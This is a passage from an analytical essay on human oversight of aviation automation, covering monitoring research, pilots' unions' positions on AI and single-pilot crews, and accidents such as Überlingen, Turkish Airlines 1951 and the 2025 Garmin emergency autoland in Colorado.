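Pilots' contribution to safety is also hard to measure. A US aviation rulemaking committee and a national safety team set up the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group to review how crews use modern cockpit automation. Its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), contains 29 findings, some of them about what keeps risk low in the current system. Holbrook, a NASA researcher, credits the group with the estimate that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, attributes the figure to audits in which observers ride in the cockpit on routine flights. These observers can record problems that would never appear in an accident report.

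ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) uses the estimate to compare pilots' successes with their mistakes. Airlines worldwide completed about 629,000 jet flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. If human error contributed to 80 percent of accidents, a common estimate, there were about 786,000 flights for each accident of that kind. Pilots would have dealt with a malfunction on a fifth of them:

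629,000 ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 157,000.

This matches ALPA's claim that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. But many of the malfunctions were probably minor, and some flights would have ended safely if the pilots had done nothing. Still, on these figures, pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if at least one intervention in 157,000 averts an accident, which seems very likely.

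The comparison is still too easy on pilots, because it sets them against an aircraft with nobody to deal with the malfunction. It would be fairer to compare them with a machine designed to deal with it. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reports a Boeing test pilot's remark that the autopilot of a 787 stays engaged even if both engines fail. Each time engineers automate a response like this, fewer malfunctions need a pilot, and those that remain tend to be the ones engineers found hard to anticipate. At the same meeting, an Airbus test pilot who was asked about a single button that would recover an airliner from any upset replied that testing it in all the unusual cases would be very difficult.

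### Pilots also cause accidents

People who want to replace pilots also often cite the 80 percent figure in ALPA's calculation. Older studies gave similar results. *Intervention Strategies*, a NASA-hosted text, cites one from 1987 that attributed about 70 percent of jet airliner losses to crew error, and Billings himself called human error the dominant cause of accidents. Holbrook quotes a 2016 document in which Uber urged operators of future air taxis to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible for safety reasons.

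The conclusion does not follow from the percentage, because pilots make nearly all landings and would feature in most landing accidents even if they were extremely good at landing. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) adds that airlines collect large amounts of data on failures and very little on what people do to make routine flights succeed. Anyone who looks only at the failures will underestimate how much pilots contribute to safety.

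That answers the statistical argument, but pilots' mistakes still kill people. Billings wanted machines to guard against such mistakes while leaving the decision to the crew. His best example is the ground proximity warning, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. Airliners began to carry it in the mid-1970s, and accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply. The pilots still had to pull up themselves. Early versions gave so many false warnings that crews distrusted them, and in at least two accidents the pilots ignored the alarm, disabled it or reacted too slowly. A system that pulled up automatically might have saved those aircraft, but it might also have pulled up at the wrong moment during some of the false alarms.

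### Pilots' organisations on AI and smaller crews

In 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) applied the argument to artificial intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want AI systems to offer pilots options and never a fixed outcome. A system should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should decide whether to act on one, start the action, and be able to override any automation that uses the system's output. The organisations also want regulators to certify AI to the same standards as other aircraft equipment, which in their view rules out black boxes whose reasoning nobody can trace.

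The two organisations hold that pilots need control and understanding to match their responsibility. If a pilot shared decisions with an AI system, it might be unclear who was liable, and the pilot might choose whatever shifted the blame instead of what was safest. The organisations want pilots' trust in AI to come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of the system's limits, and they object to promoting trust as a branding exercise.

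Offering options makes sense for a decision such as where to divert, when the crew has time to compare airports, but much less for the flare, which lasts a few seconds. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent an AI system from choosing an airport when nobody aboard could choose one, so it would need an exception for such emergencies.

IFALPA also opposes plans to leave one pilot alone in an airliner's cockpit. In August 2025, it and the federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The paper covers two proposals. The first would let one pilot rest for part of the flight while the other flew alone, and the second would put a single pilot in charge throughout. The organisations argue that a second pilot catches the first pilot's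 mistakes and can take over if that pilot falls ill. They add that a lone pilot would have more work and get more tired, and that junior pilots would have fewer chances to learn from experienced ones. The paper also cites EASA's conclusion that nobody can currently show that flights with a reduced crew are as safe as normal ones.

Airlines have removed people from the cockpit before. Better radios replaced the radio operator, navigation equipment replaced the navigator, and automation allowed airlines to drop the third crew member from many jets. Billings found that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen during the first ten years of highly automated aircraft with two pilots. This weakens any general claim that smaller crews are more dangerous. But after the cut from three people to two, the pilots could still check each other's work. A pilot flying alone has no one to do this, so the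 union case is stronger against the move to one pilot than it was against the earlier reductions.

Pilots' unions also have jobs to protect. In *Examining the Future of Automation in Commercialized Flight*, Bliss and Wise (2023) interviewed 15 US airline pilots and found job insecurity among their reactions to fully automated cockpits. In their paper, the ECA and IFALPA want companies to compensate pilots collectively for the flight data used to develop AI, a demand that concerns money as well as safety. Airlines and manufacturers have an interest too. Bliss and Wise cite an estimate that moving towards pilotless airliners could save airlines as much as $60 billion a year.

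Both sides stand to gain, but people with less at stake also support keeping pilots informed and able to intervene. Billings and Holbrook worked for NASA, although people from ALPA, Boeing and Douglas were among those who reviewed Billings's draft. *Lessons Lost* (2021), a literature review published by the research organisation MITRE, also urges designers of autonomous aircraft to apply what airlines learned from earlier automation accidents. These sources do not establish the unions' stronger claim that automation cannot make up for a missing second pilot. EASA's finding concerns what anyone can demonstrate now, and better evidence could change it.

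## The view that a person watching a machine is a weak safeguard

A pilot who stays in command of an automatic landing spends most of it watching. The authority to take over helps only if the pilot notices the fault, understands it and still has the skill to land. Some researchers think designers should not count on this.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of this argument. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore keeps the rare, difficult part of the job and has to watch the equipment do the easy part.

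The easy work that automation takes over also kept the operator in practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. A person who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

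She worried that the problem would get worse, because former manual operators ran the automated plants of her day and their successors would never have had the same practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

### Four problems for a pilot watching autoland

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) extend this argument to algorithms that help people make decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner on parole. They divide the difficulty of supervising a reliable system into four problems, and a pilot watching autoland could face all of them.

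People cannot check a computer's work as fast as the computer does it. During the flare, autoland continually calculates control adjustments from the aircraft's height and motion. The pilot cannot repeat those calculations and can judge only whether the aircraft seems to be landing normally. In thick fog, there may be little outside to judge by. If engineers automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the pilot's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

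According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This limit matters less for autoland than for a long cruise, because the last ten miles take only about four minutes. A crew at the end of a night flight may still find it difficult to stay attentive for that long.

The attitudinal problem comes from trust. After hundreds of good automatic landings, a captain may assume the next will be good and attend to something else (automation complacency), or believe the autopilot's displays over the view through the windscreen (automation bias). Zerilli and colleagues focus on this problem. They hold that it affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to cure it. Both claims depend on experiments.

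The currency problem is that pilots lose skills they don't practice. A captain who leaves every difficult landing to the autopilot may have to take over one night at 150 feet in a crosswind. Airline pilots still make most landings by hand, so their basic skill should be fairly fresh, but they get much less practice at rescuing an automatic landing that has started badly.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

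People watch a bad system closely because they expect it to fail. As the system improves, they relax and catch a smaller share of its failures. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think the danger from complacency rises with reliability, until the system is so good that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. They think cars that steer themselves while the driver watches the road are still in the dangerous range, reliable enough for drivers to relax but not reliable enough to go unwatched.

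Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a landing system fails once in 100 landings, and its wary crews miss only one failure in 1,000. In a million landings, it fails 10,000 times and the crews miss ten of those failures. A better system fails once in 10,000 landings, or 100 times in a million. If its crews have relaxed and miss one failure in five, 20 go uncorrected. That is twice as many as with the first system, even though the second is 100 times more reliable. A third system fails once in ten million landings. Even if its crews miss every failure, it is 200 times safer than the second.

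But the second system does worse only because its crews are 200 times as likely to miss a failure, which outweighs the hundredfold gain in reliability. If crews missed one failure in 20 with the first system, they could be at most 20 times as likely to miss one with the second, which would then be safer even with nobody watching. A fairly reliable system can therefore be harder to supervise without causing more accidents. To find out whether it causes more, someone has to measure both how often it fails and how often people catch the failures.

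### Three strategies and six principles

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a decision tool should generally not replace human judgement in high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly better than a human. They doubt that anyone can cure complacency directly, so they offer three strategies for working around it.

One approach is to use a system that is obviously imperfect, if its help is still worth having. A parole board might consult a program that finds patterns in millions of records, as long as its members know that the program is often wrong and keep thinking for themselves. This is the main exception to the better-than-human rule, and the four researchers urge great caution with it because people may stop checking the program as it improves.

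Another strategy is to divide the task, automating only the parts that a machine does extremely well and leaving a person with absorbing work on the rest. The remaining strategy is to wait until a system is better than a human before giving it the whole task. Zerilli and colleagues consider dividing the task the most promising strategy, provided that the automated parts are near-perfect. Otherwise somebody has to watch those parts, which brings back the problem of human monitoring on a smaller scale.

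They also propose six principles for designing such a division.

| Principle | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | Make clear which parts of the decision belong to the person and which to the computer. |
| Complementarity | Give each part to whichever does it better, and keep people from interfering with the computer's parts. |
| Dynamism | Let control pass back and forth where this improves performance and both sides can do the task safely. |
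| Co-evolution | Let users adapt the tool as their needs change. |
| Pragmatism | Fit the tool to existing practice, even if that practice looks old-fashioned. |
| Context-sensitivity | Give the other principles different weight in different settings. |

Complementarity conflicts directly with Billings's demand that a pilot be able to overrule the automation. Dynamism is easier to reconcile with that demand, since a pilot who often takes back the controls stays in practice.

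Their example of a good division of work comes from New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts some 96 percent of them. In 2018 it was planning to let an algorithm accept straightforward claims, such as one for stitches in a cut, and pass the rest to staff. Because the algorithm could not decline a claim, its mistakes would cost the insurer some money but would not deprive an injured person of help, and nobody would have to watch it for wrongful refusals. Autoland lacks this advantage, because a wrong decision to land can kill people. A comparable landing system would be allowed to break off an approach but not to land.

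Zerilli and colleagues also see promise in catch trials, in which designers deliberately introduce errors to keep supervisors alert. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Catch trials are meant to reduce trust somewhat, but a pilot who had just seen several false faults might hesitate over a real one at 100 feet. Catch trials therefore seem safer in a simulator than on a real approach.

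### When oversight excuses a bad algorithm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that if people are bad at supervising the software that public agencies use in their decisions, a rule requiring them to do so could do harm as well as fail to help. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people cannot do what most of them require. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he also points out that overseers often have many cases and little time.

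Green's larger worry is that such policies make flawed algorithms acceptable. Suppose an agency wants to use a program that often misjudges which families need a visit from child protection staff. Critics object, and the agency answers that a caseworker will review every recommendation. This sounds reassuring, so the agency adopts the program without fixing it. When the program causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

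Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. He does not want agencies simply to remove the human, since that would not fix a bad algorithm.

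His survey covers only what governments have written down, so it cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a flawed program if they had been unable to promise oversight. That makes the claim that these policies legitimise bad algorithms harder to establish than the claim that oversight often fails. The burden of proof he proposes is sensible either way, and aviation authorities already put a similar one on the makers of landing systems. But a government could apply the rule too strictly if it rejected every imperfect algorithm and kept officials who made more mistakes.

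### Automating the whole function

Engineers can also avoid relying on a supervisor by automating a function so completely that nobody has to take over. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, calls this "vertically applied automation". She told The Air Current that it is generally safer because it reduces or removes the errors that arise when people and machines interact.

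One such error probably caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 in France in 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew apparently failed to change the autopilot's mode, so it treated the number they entered for their descent as a different kind of instruction. Other crews have lost track of the situation when an autopilot disconnected with little warning. Both errors happen when a person and a machine share a task.

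In many older piston aircraft, the pilot uses a lever to adjust the mixture of fuel and air as the aircraft climbs into thinner air. With the wrong mixture, the engine can lose power or overheat. With full authority digital engine control (FADEC), the pilot still chooses how much power to ask for, but no longer shares control of the fuel flow with the computer that sets it. According to a white paper from the US Department of Transportation (2024), an aircraft with FADEC has no backup mode in which the pilot must control the mixture directly. The pilot has less to learn and fewer chances to make a mistake.

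Pilots do not have to monitor the fuel calculations for errors, so they have no mixture-setting skill to maintain. If the control fails completely, the engine may stop. That is serious, but pilots train for engine failure and usually recognise it. This fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

The example also shows why it matters where engineers draw the boundary of a function. FADEC can take over the fuel supply entirely because the pilot can control the engine's power without touching the mixture. But a landing involves the radio beam, the weather, other aircraft and whatever is on the runway. An autopilot that performs the flare perfectly has not automated the whole landing if a person still has to notice a truck on the runway. In *Making Autonomous Flight a Reality*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM, Dietrich recommends dividing work between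 aircraft and people one function at a time, which is more useful than asking whether an entire aircraft should be autonomous.

Pilots' organisations would resist taking this view very far. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) calls for pilots to be able to take full control from any system that can move the flight control surfaces or change the thrust. Read literally, that would rule out FADEC, since nobody in the cockpit can meter the fuel by hand. IFALPA may be satisfied as long as the pilot can set the power and shut the engine down, but that compromise would not work for a landing system that locked the pilot out.

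### Better than which human?

Zerilli and colleagues use "near-perfect" and "better than human" almost interchangeably, but a system can outperform people and still be far from perfect. One of their own examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 percent of the time, against 60 percent for a group of 83 legal experts. A lawyer who followed the software blindly would do better than one who ignored it, but one who used it and stayed alert might do better still. Complacency would lose that further advantage, and it stops mattering only when a person could not have improved on the system's answer.

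The comparison also changes with the conditions. In fog that cuts visibility to 75 metres, a pilot with no special guidance could not land safely, so autoland is clearly better. On a clear day, with a departing jet disturbing the beam, a pilot who can see the runway compares much better with autoland. Even if autoland were better than pilots on average across all landings, a captain who relied on that average could leave it on when it was worse.

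The human standard can also fall. If pilots stop practising, they will land less well, and a machine may become better than them without improving. Regulators can avoid this by fixing the standard in advance, as the British did for automatic landing.

### Who deals with the failures that remain

Removing the person does not stop the system from failing. Bainbridge noted that some plants can shut down when something goes wrong, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Where a failure would be too fast for a person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system.

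A fail-operational autoland system is consistent with this advice for single failures of its own equipment. Emergency autoland is only partly consistent with it, because the system cannot abort a landing and try again.

The two pilots who left emergency autoland on over Colorado had put on oxygen masks after their King Air lost cabin pressure. According to The Air Current, one of them said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another speaker explained that they would have to cancel the automatic landing to change frequency. The aircraft's flight manual did not tell them that the system could not go around. Garmin had avoided the problems of supervision by designing the system for an empty cockpit, but those problems returned when pilots were there to supervise it.

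Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of Bainbridge's diagnosis but would keep the supervisor. Their subject is AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. Users get so many requests that they start approving them without reading them, and constant use of the agents weakens the skills users need to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and show users what the agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them practice at the task itself.

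*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that designers may need to limit a system's speed or scope to what people can supervise. Bainbridge had proposed much the same for computers whose decisions an operator must check in detail. Such a limit could work well for an agent that edits files, since the agent can pause while somebody reads the changes. A crew 100 feet above the runway has only seconds, however well designed the display is, and can gain time only by going around.

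## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result

A crew 100 feet above the runway can break off the landing, but somebody has to make that decision. When a pilot disagrees with a machine or with a controller on the ground, one of them has to prevail, and somebody has to answer for the result. Investigators have described several such cases in enough detail to compare who had the right information, who could still act on it, and who was blamed.

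### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were heading for the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds later near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people died.

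The system, called TCAS, uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to work out their distance, altitude and time to closest approach. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident, TCAS alerts a crew flying above 20,000 feet to other traffic 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without first asking the controller.

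In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left. The Boeing's pilots reported their descent by radio, but the controller had turned to another screen to deal with a late arrival at a different airport and did not hear them.

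The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's late instruction would probably have worked on its own. The Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet by the time it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The two TCAS instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them.

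The pilots had no clear rule for which plan to follow. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, found that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" when TCAS issued an instruction. The Tupolev's operations manual put the controller first. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's crew had trained under American guidance that put TCAS first, and both crews followed their training.

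The BFU asked ICAO in October 2002 to give TCAS instructions priority over a controller's. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO made this change to its rules in November 2003. A crew that receives a TCAS instruction must now follow it even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite.

Any clear rule would have been better than none, but ICAO had good reasons to prefer TCAS. TCAS issues an instruction only after the controller's attempts to keep the aircraft apart have failed or come too late. It also coordinates the two aircraft directly, while a controller has to reach each crew by radio. The controller also had older information. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not appear on his screen until eight seconds before the collision. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but thought that a pilot in this position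 has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

ICAO could have learned this from an earlier near miss. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Air Lines aircraft and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The DC-10's crew complied, but the 747's crew kept descending too. The crews could see each other, and the 747's pilots dived at the last moment to pass underneath, seriously injuring nine people. Japanese investigators urged ICAO to stress that crews must always comply with TCAS, but their recommendations came a few weeks after Überlingen.

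Some pilots have broken the rule since ICAO adopted it. Near Fribourg in Switzerland in 2011, the two pilots of a small business jet started to climb as TCAS instructed, then descended because a controller told them to. According to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, they passed 0.6 nautical miles from an Airbus airliner at almost the same height. Both pilots were experienced and held management posts at their airline, and the investigators found no explanation for what they did.

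### When the pilots have the authority but not the facts

The Tupolev's crew at least knew they had received two conflicting instructions. The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 did not realise until very late that they had a decision to make.

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people aboard when its left radio altimeter gave a height of minus eight feet. The right altimeter was working, and the autopilot was using it. But the automatic throttle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one detected its own fault, which it didn't. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it normally does in the last 27 feet of a landing. The autopilot, still following the glideslope,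 kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft up as the speed fell.

The crew had selected 144 knots. The speed dropped below that at a height of 750 feet, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed reading began to flash. None of the three pilots reacted until the control column shook at 460 feet to warn of a stall. The first officer immediately pushed the throttle levers forward. Then the captain took control, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward, but by then the aircraft had stalled with only about 350 feet left. It crashed in a field short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

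Final authority did not help here, because the captain used it to take over from a first officer who was already doing the right thing. A comparator like the one Howard designed for the VC10 would probably have helped more, because two altimeters on the aircraft gave readings hundreds of feet apart and the throttle's logic did not compare them.

The pilots could not have known that the throttle was using the false height, because neither their manuals nor their training explained the connection. The controllers had also brought the aircraft in too high and too close to the runway. It had to slow down and descend to reach the glideslope, so idle engines looked normal at first. But the pilots could see their airspeed, and one of them was there to warn the other two about anything they missed. He had pointed out the altimeter fault but said nothing about the falling speed until the stall warning.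 It is fair to say both that Boeing had not told the crew what they needed to know about the throttle and that the crew failed to watch their airspeed, the most important number on the display.

Boeing had known about the problem for years. In 2004, its safety review board discussed two flights on which the same fault had cut the power, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, partly because the pilots would get enough warning to step in. That year it told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or automatic throttle for a landing if an altimeter was not working before departure, but it gave pilots no procedure for an altimeter that failed in flight. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have informed airlines and pilots.

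In Boeing's defence, it was receiving about 13,000 technical reports a year on this generation of the 737, and very few concerned altimeter faults that affected automatic flight. Pilots reported only a fraction of the faults they saw. The crews in two similar incidents shortly before the accident had not reported them, because the fault did not reappear on the ground or on the flight home.

Boeing relied on pilots in the same way when it designed the 737 MAX. A function called MCAS lowered the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because it assumed that a crew would treat any malfunction as a familiar fault in the tail's trim system and switch the trim motor off. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air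 flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor, but at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. So although pilots should certainly have had an explanation in the manual, it might not have saved the second aircraft. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. The Qantas accident showed that comparing sensors can also fail, but a design that relies on one sensor cannot detect the error at all.

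### A go-around that did not happen

In Munich, the misleading signal came from outside the aircraft, and the captain tried to stop the landing. BFU's *Investigation Report* on Singapore Airlines flight 327 describes a Boeing 777 that arrived from Manchester on 3 November 2011 with 162 people aboard. About an hour before the plane arrived, the morning fog had lifted enough for the airport to return to normal spacing between aircraft. Visibility was two kilometres and the cloud base 300 feet. The captain chose an automatic landing, which his airline's manual recommended in such weather.

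The controller did not know this. He was working through a queue of delayed departures and let a smaller jet take off ahead of the 777. As the 777 crossed the start of the runway, the departing jet was flying low in front of the localizer antenna and distorting the signal. All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same distortion, so nothing on board indicated a fault. The disturbance was also too brief for the ground equipment monitoring the beam to register.

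At about 30 feet, the crew noticed the aircraft drifting left. The captain pressed the switch for an automatic go-around just as the left wheels touched the runway. But touchdown had disabled that function, as Boeing had intended, so the aircraft stayed on the ground and the autopilot kept steering. About seven seconds after touchdown, the 777 left the runway at 123 knots and rolled through the grass for about 400 metres. The pilots then pushed the right rudder pedals hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft swung back, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was injured, and the only damage was to some crops.

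The captain rightly decided to abandon the landing and acted within seconds, but he used a control that had just stopped working. He could have disconnected the autopilot with a switch on the control column and steered by hand, and the airline's manuals warned crews to be ready to do this. But he had prepared for an automatic go-around, and both pilots were confused when it did not start. Billings's demand that a pilot be able to intervene is therefore incomplete, because the pilot must also know which way of intervening still works.

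The controller could have prevented the incident more easily than the crew. His employer told the BFU that he would have held the departing jet if he had known about the automatic landing. The protected areas near the antennas were still clear, so he could have restored the wider spacing with little effort. The BFU recommended making it standard worldwide for crews to tell the controller when they plan an automatic landing without low-visibility procedures in force.

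### When a fixed rule beats discretion

TCAS can be wrong, so the rule that crews must follow its instructions takes away a choice that could occasionally save an aircraft. Whether the rule prevents more accidents than it causes depends on how often crews would otherwise reject good instructions.

Letting crews overrule TCAS can do more harm than good, even if they recognise most of its bad instructions, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10,000 crews receive a TCAS instruction, and that following it would be dangerous in ten cases. If every crew obeys, there are ten dangerous encounters. Now suppose that crews may use their judgement, and that they reject eight of the ten bad instructions but also one in 100 of the good ones. They avoid eight dangerous encounters but wrongly reject about 100 good instructions. If only a tenth of those mistakes put anyone in danger, discretion causes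 about ten dangerous encounters while preventing eight. If all of them do, crews would have to reject fewer than one good instruction in 1,250 for discretion to reduce the number of dangerous encounters.

A TCAS instruction is also one part of a plan for two aircraft. If each crew independently obeyed 95 percent of the time, at least one crew would disobey in almost one encounter in ten. A crew cannot know whether the other is obeying and has no time to ask.

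In clear weather, by contrast, a rule that barred pilots from overriding autoland would be foolish. The pilots can see the runway, so they have better evidence than the system about where the aircraft is going. If they disconnect a working autopilot, they have to land by hand, which airline pilots do routinely, and no other crew is relying on the autopilot to stay on. A needless disconnection therefore does very little harm compared with a missed fault.

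In dense fog, the crew of a fail-operational aircraft below its alert height may see almost nothing outside, and they are seconds from landing. Crews therefore follow a fixed rule to ignore a single failure of the duplicated equipment and land. Stopping to discuss the failure would use up the little time they have left.

A fixed rule in favour of the machine makes sense when the person has little time and no better information, and when a mistaken override is dangerous. The case is stronger if other people need to predict what the person will do. But the machine's information must be sound. A rule to obey the automatic throttle or MCAS would have made the accidents involving them even harder to avoid.

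Some fixed rules restrict the crew without giving a machine the last word. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to go around if, in poor visibility, they had not finished preparing for the landing by 1,000 feet. The crew of flight 1951 were still working through their landing checklist well below that height. If they had followed the rule, they would have gone around before their speed fell below the one they had selected, without needing to know anything about the altimeter. The Dutch Safety Board thought the captain probably did not see continuing as a threat to safety. Pilots often break such rules for that reason. One reason to have the rules is that danger is not always obvious.

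Designers also have to plan for people who disobey. TCAS can reverse its instructions if one of the crews goes the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in height in the direction that suits the new instructions. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended so closely together that TCAS never reversed its instructions. The conditions exist because frequent reversals would make pilots trust the system less, so the designers gave up some protection against disobedient crews to encourage other crews to obey. That was a reasonable choice if nearly everyone followed TCAS, but in 2002 some airlines were still teaching pilots to put the controller first.

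### The landing in Colorado

The first real use of emergency autoland raised the question of what a healthy crew should do if the system takes over, which its manual had not covered. On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. in a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. They had no passengers because their company, Buffalo River Aviation, was only repositioning the aircraft. A workshop had installed emergency autoland in it ten months earlier.

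As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. People who breathe the air at that height can become too confused to fly within minutes, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. According to AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the Garmin equipment starts an emergency descent to 15,000 feet when the cabin loses pressure, and begins the landing sequence if the pilots do not intervene. The pilots left the system on, and it selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

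The system then announced on the radio that it would land there in 19 minutes, on runway 30 right. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the message, which gave "pilot incapacitation" as the reason. This was false, and resulted from Garmin's assumption that nobody aboard would be able to fly. The pilots had little chance to correct the message because only the emergency frequency was available.

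The controller closed the airport to other traffic, and the aircraft landed at 2:19. The emergency response puzzled the local fire department, since neither man needed treatment. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* first reported that a pilot had lost consciousness, but its editors later corrected the article. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reported that the aircraft was flown to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without cabin pressure.

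Chris Townsley, Buffalo River's chief executive, said the crew left the system on because they were in icing cloud over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system allowed only full control or none. He said they monitored it throughout and were ready to take over. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current investigated the flight, so this account of their reasoning comes from their employer, which has an interest in defending it.

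The decision seems to go beyond what the aircraft's flight manual allows. The manual's FAA-approved supplement on emergency autoland limits the system to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits it in normal operations. The FAA was less strict when it told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate the system, and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency". King Air Magazine described the system as a tool for other emergencies too. The system had also started by itself, without the crew pressing the button. In any case, a captain may break the rules as far as an emergency requires, and a sudden loss of pressure in icing cloud over mountains is clearly an emergency.

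The decision to leave the flying to the system was probably wise at first, because a pilot who is short of oxygen may feel well while making bad decisions, and the system did not depend on the crew's judgement. The reasons for it became weaker as the aircraft descended. If the pilots were fit to take over at any moment, as Townsley said, they could have cancelled the emergency landing, explained the situation to the controller and flown the approach with the ordinary autopilot. They would then have been able to go around.

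They may not have known they were giving this up, because the manual's supplement covers only faults that might arise before a flight or after an accidental activation. It is also unclear whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who end up watching the system. The safe landing does not show whether the crew chose well, because a healthy crew would very likely have landed safely too.

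The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, was gathering information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither appears to have published any findings since. In June 2026, a Garmin spokeswoman told AIN that the system had performed as expected. Garmin could still improve it by letting a conscious pilot correct the radio message and change frequency without cancelling the landing. That would help any crew in this position, whether or not regulators decide to let healthy pilots leave the system on.

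### Performing the task and answering for it

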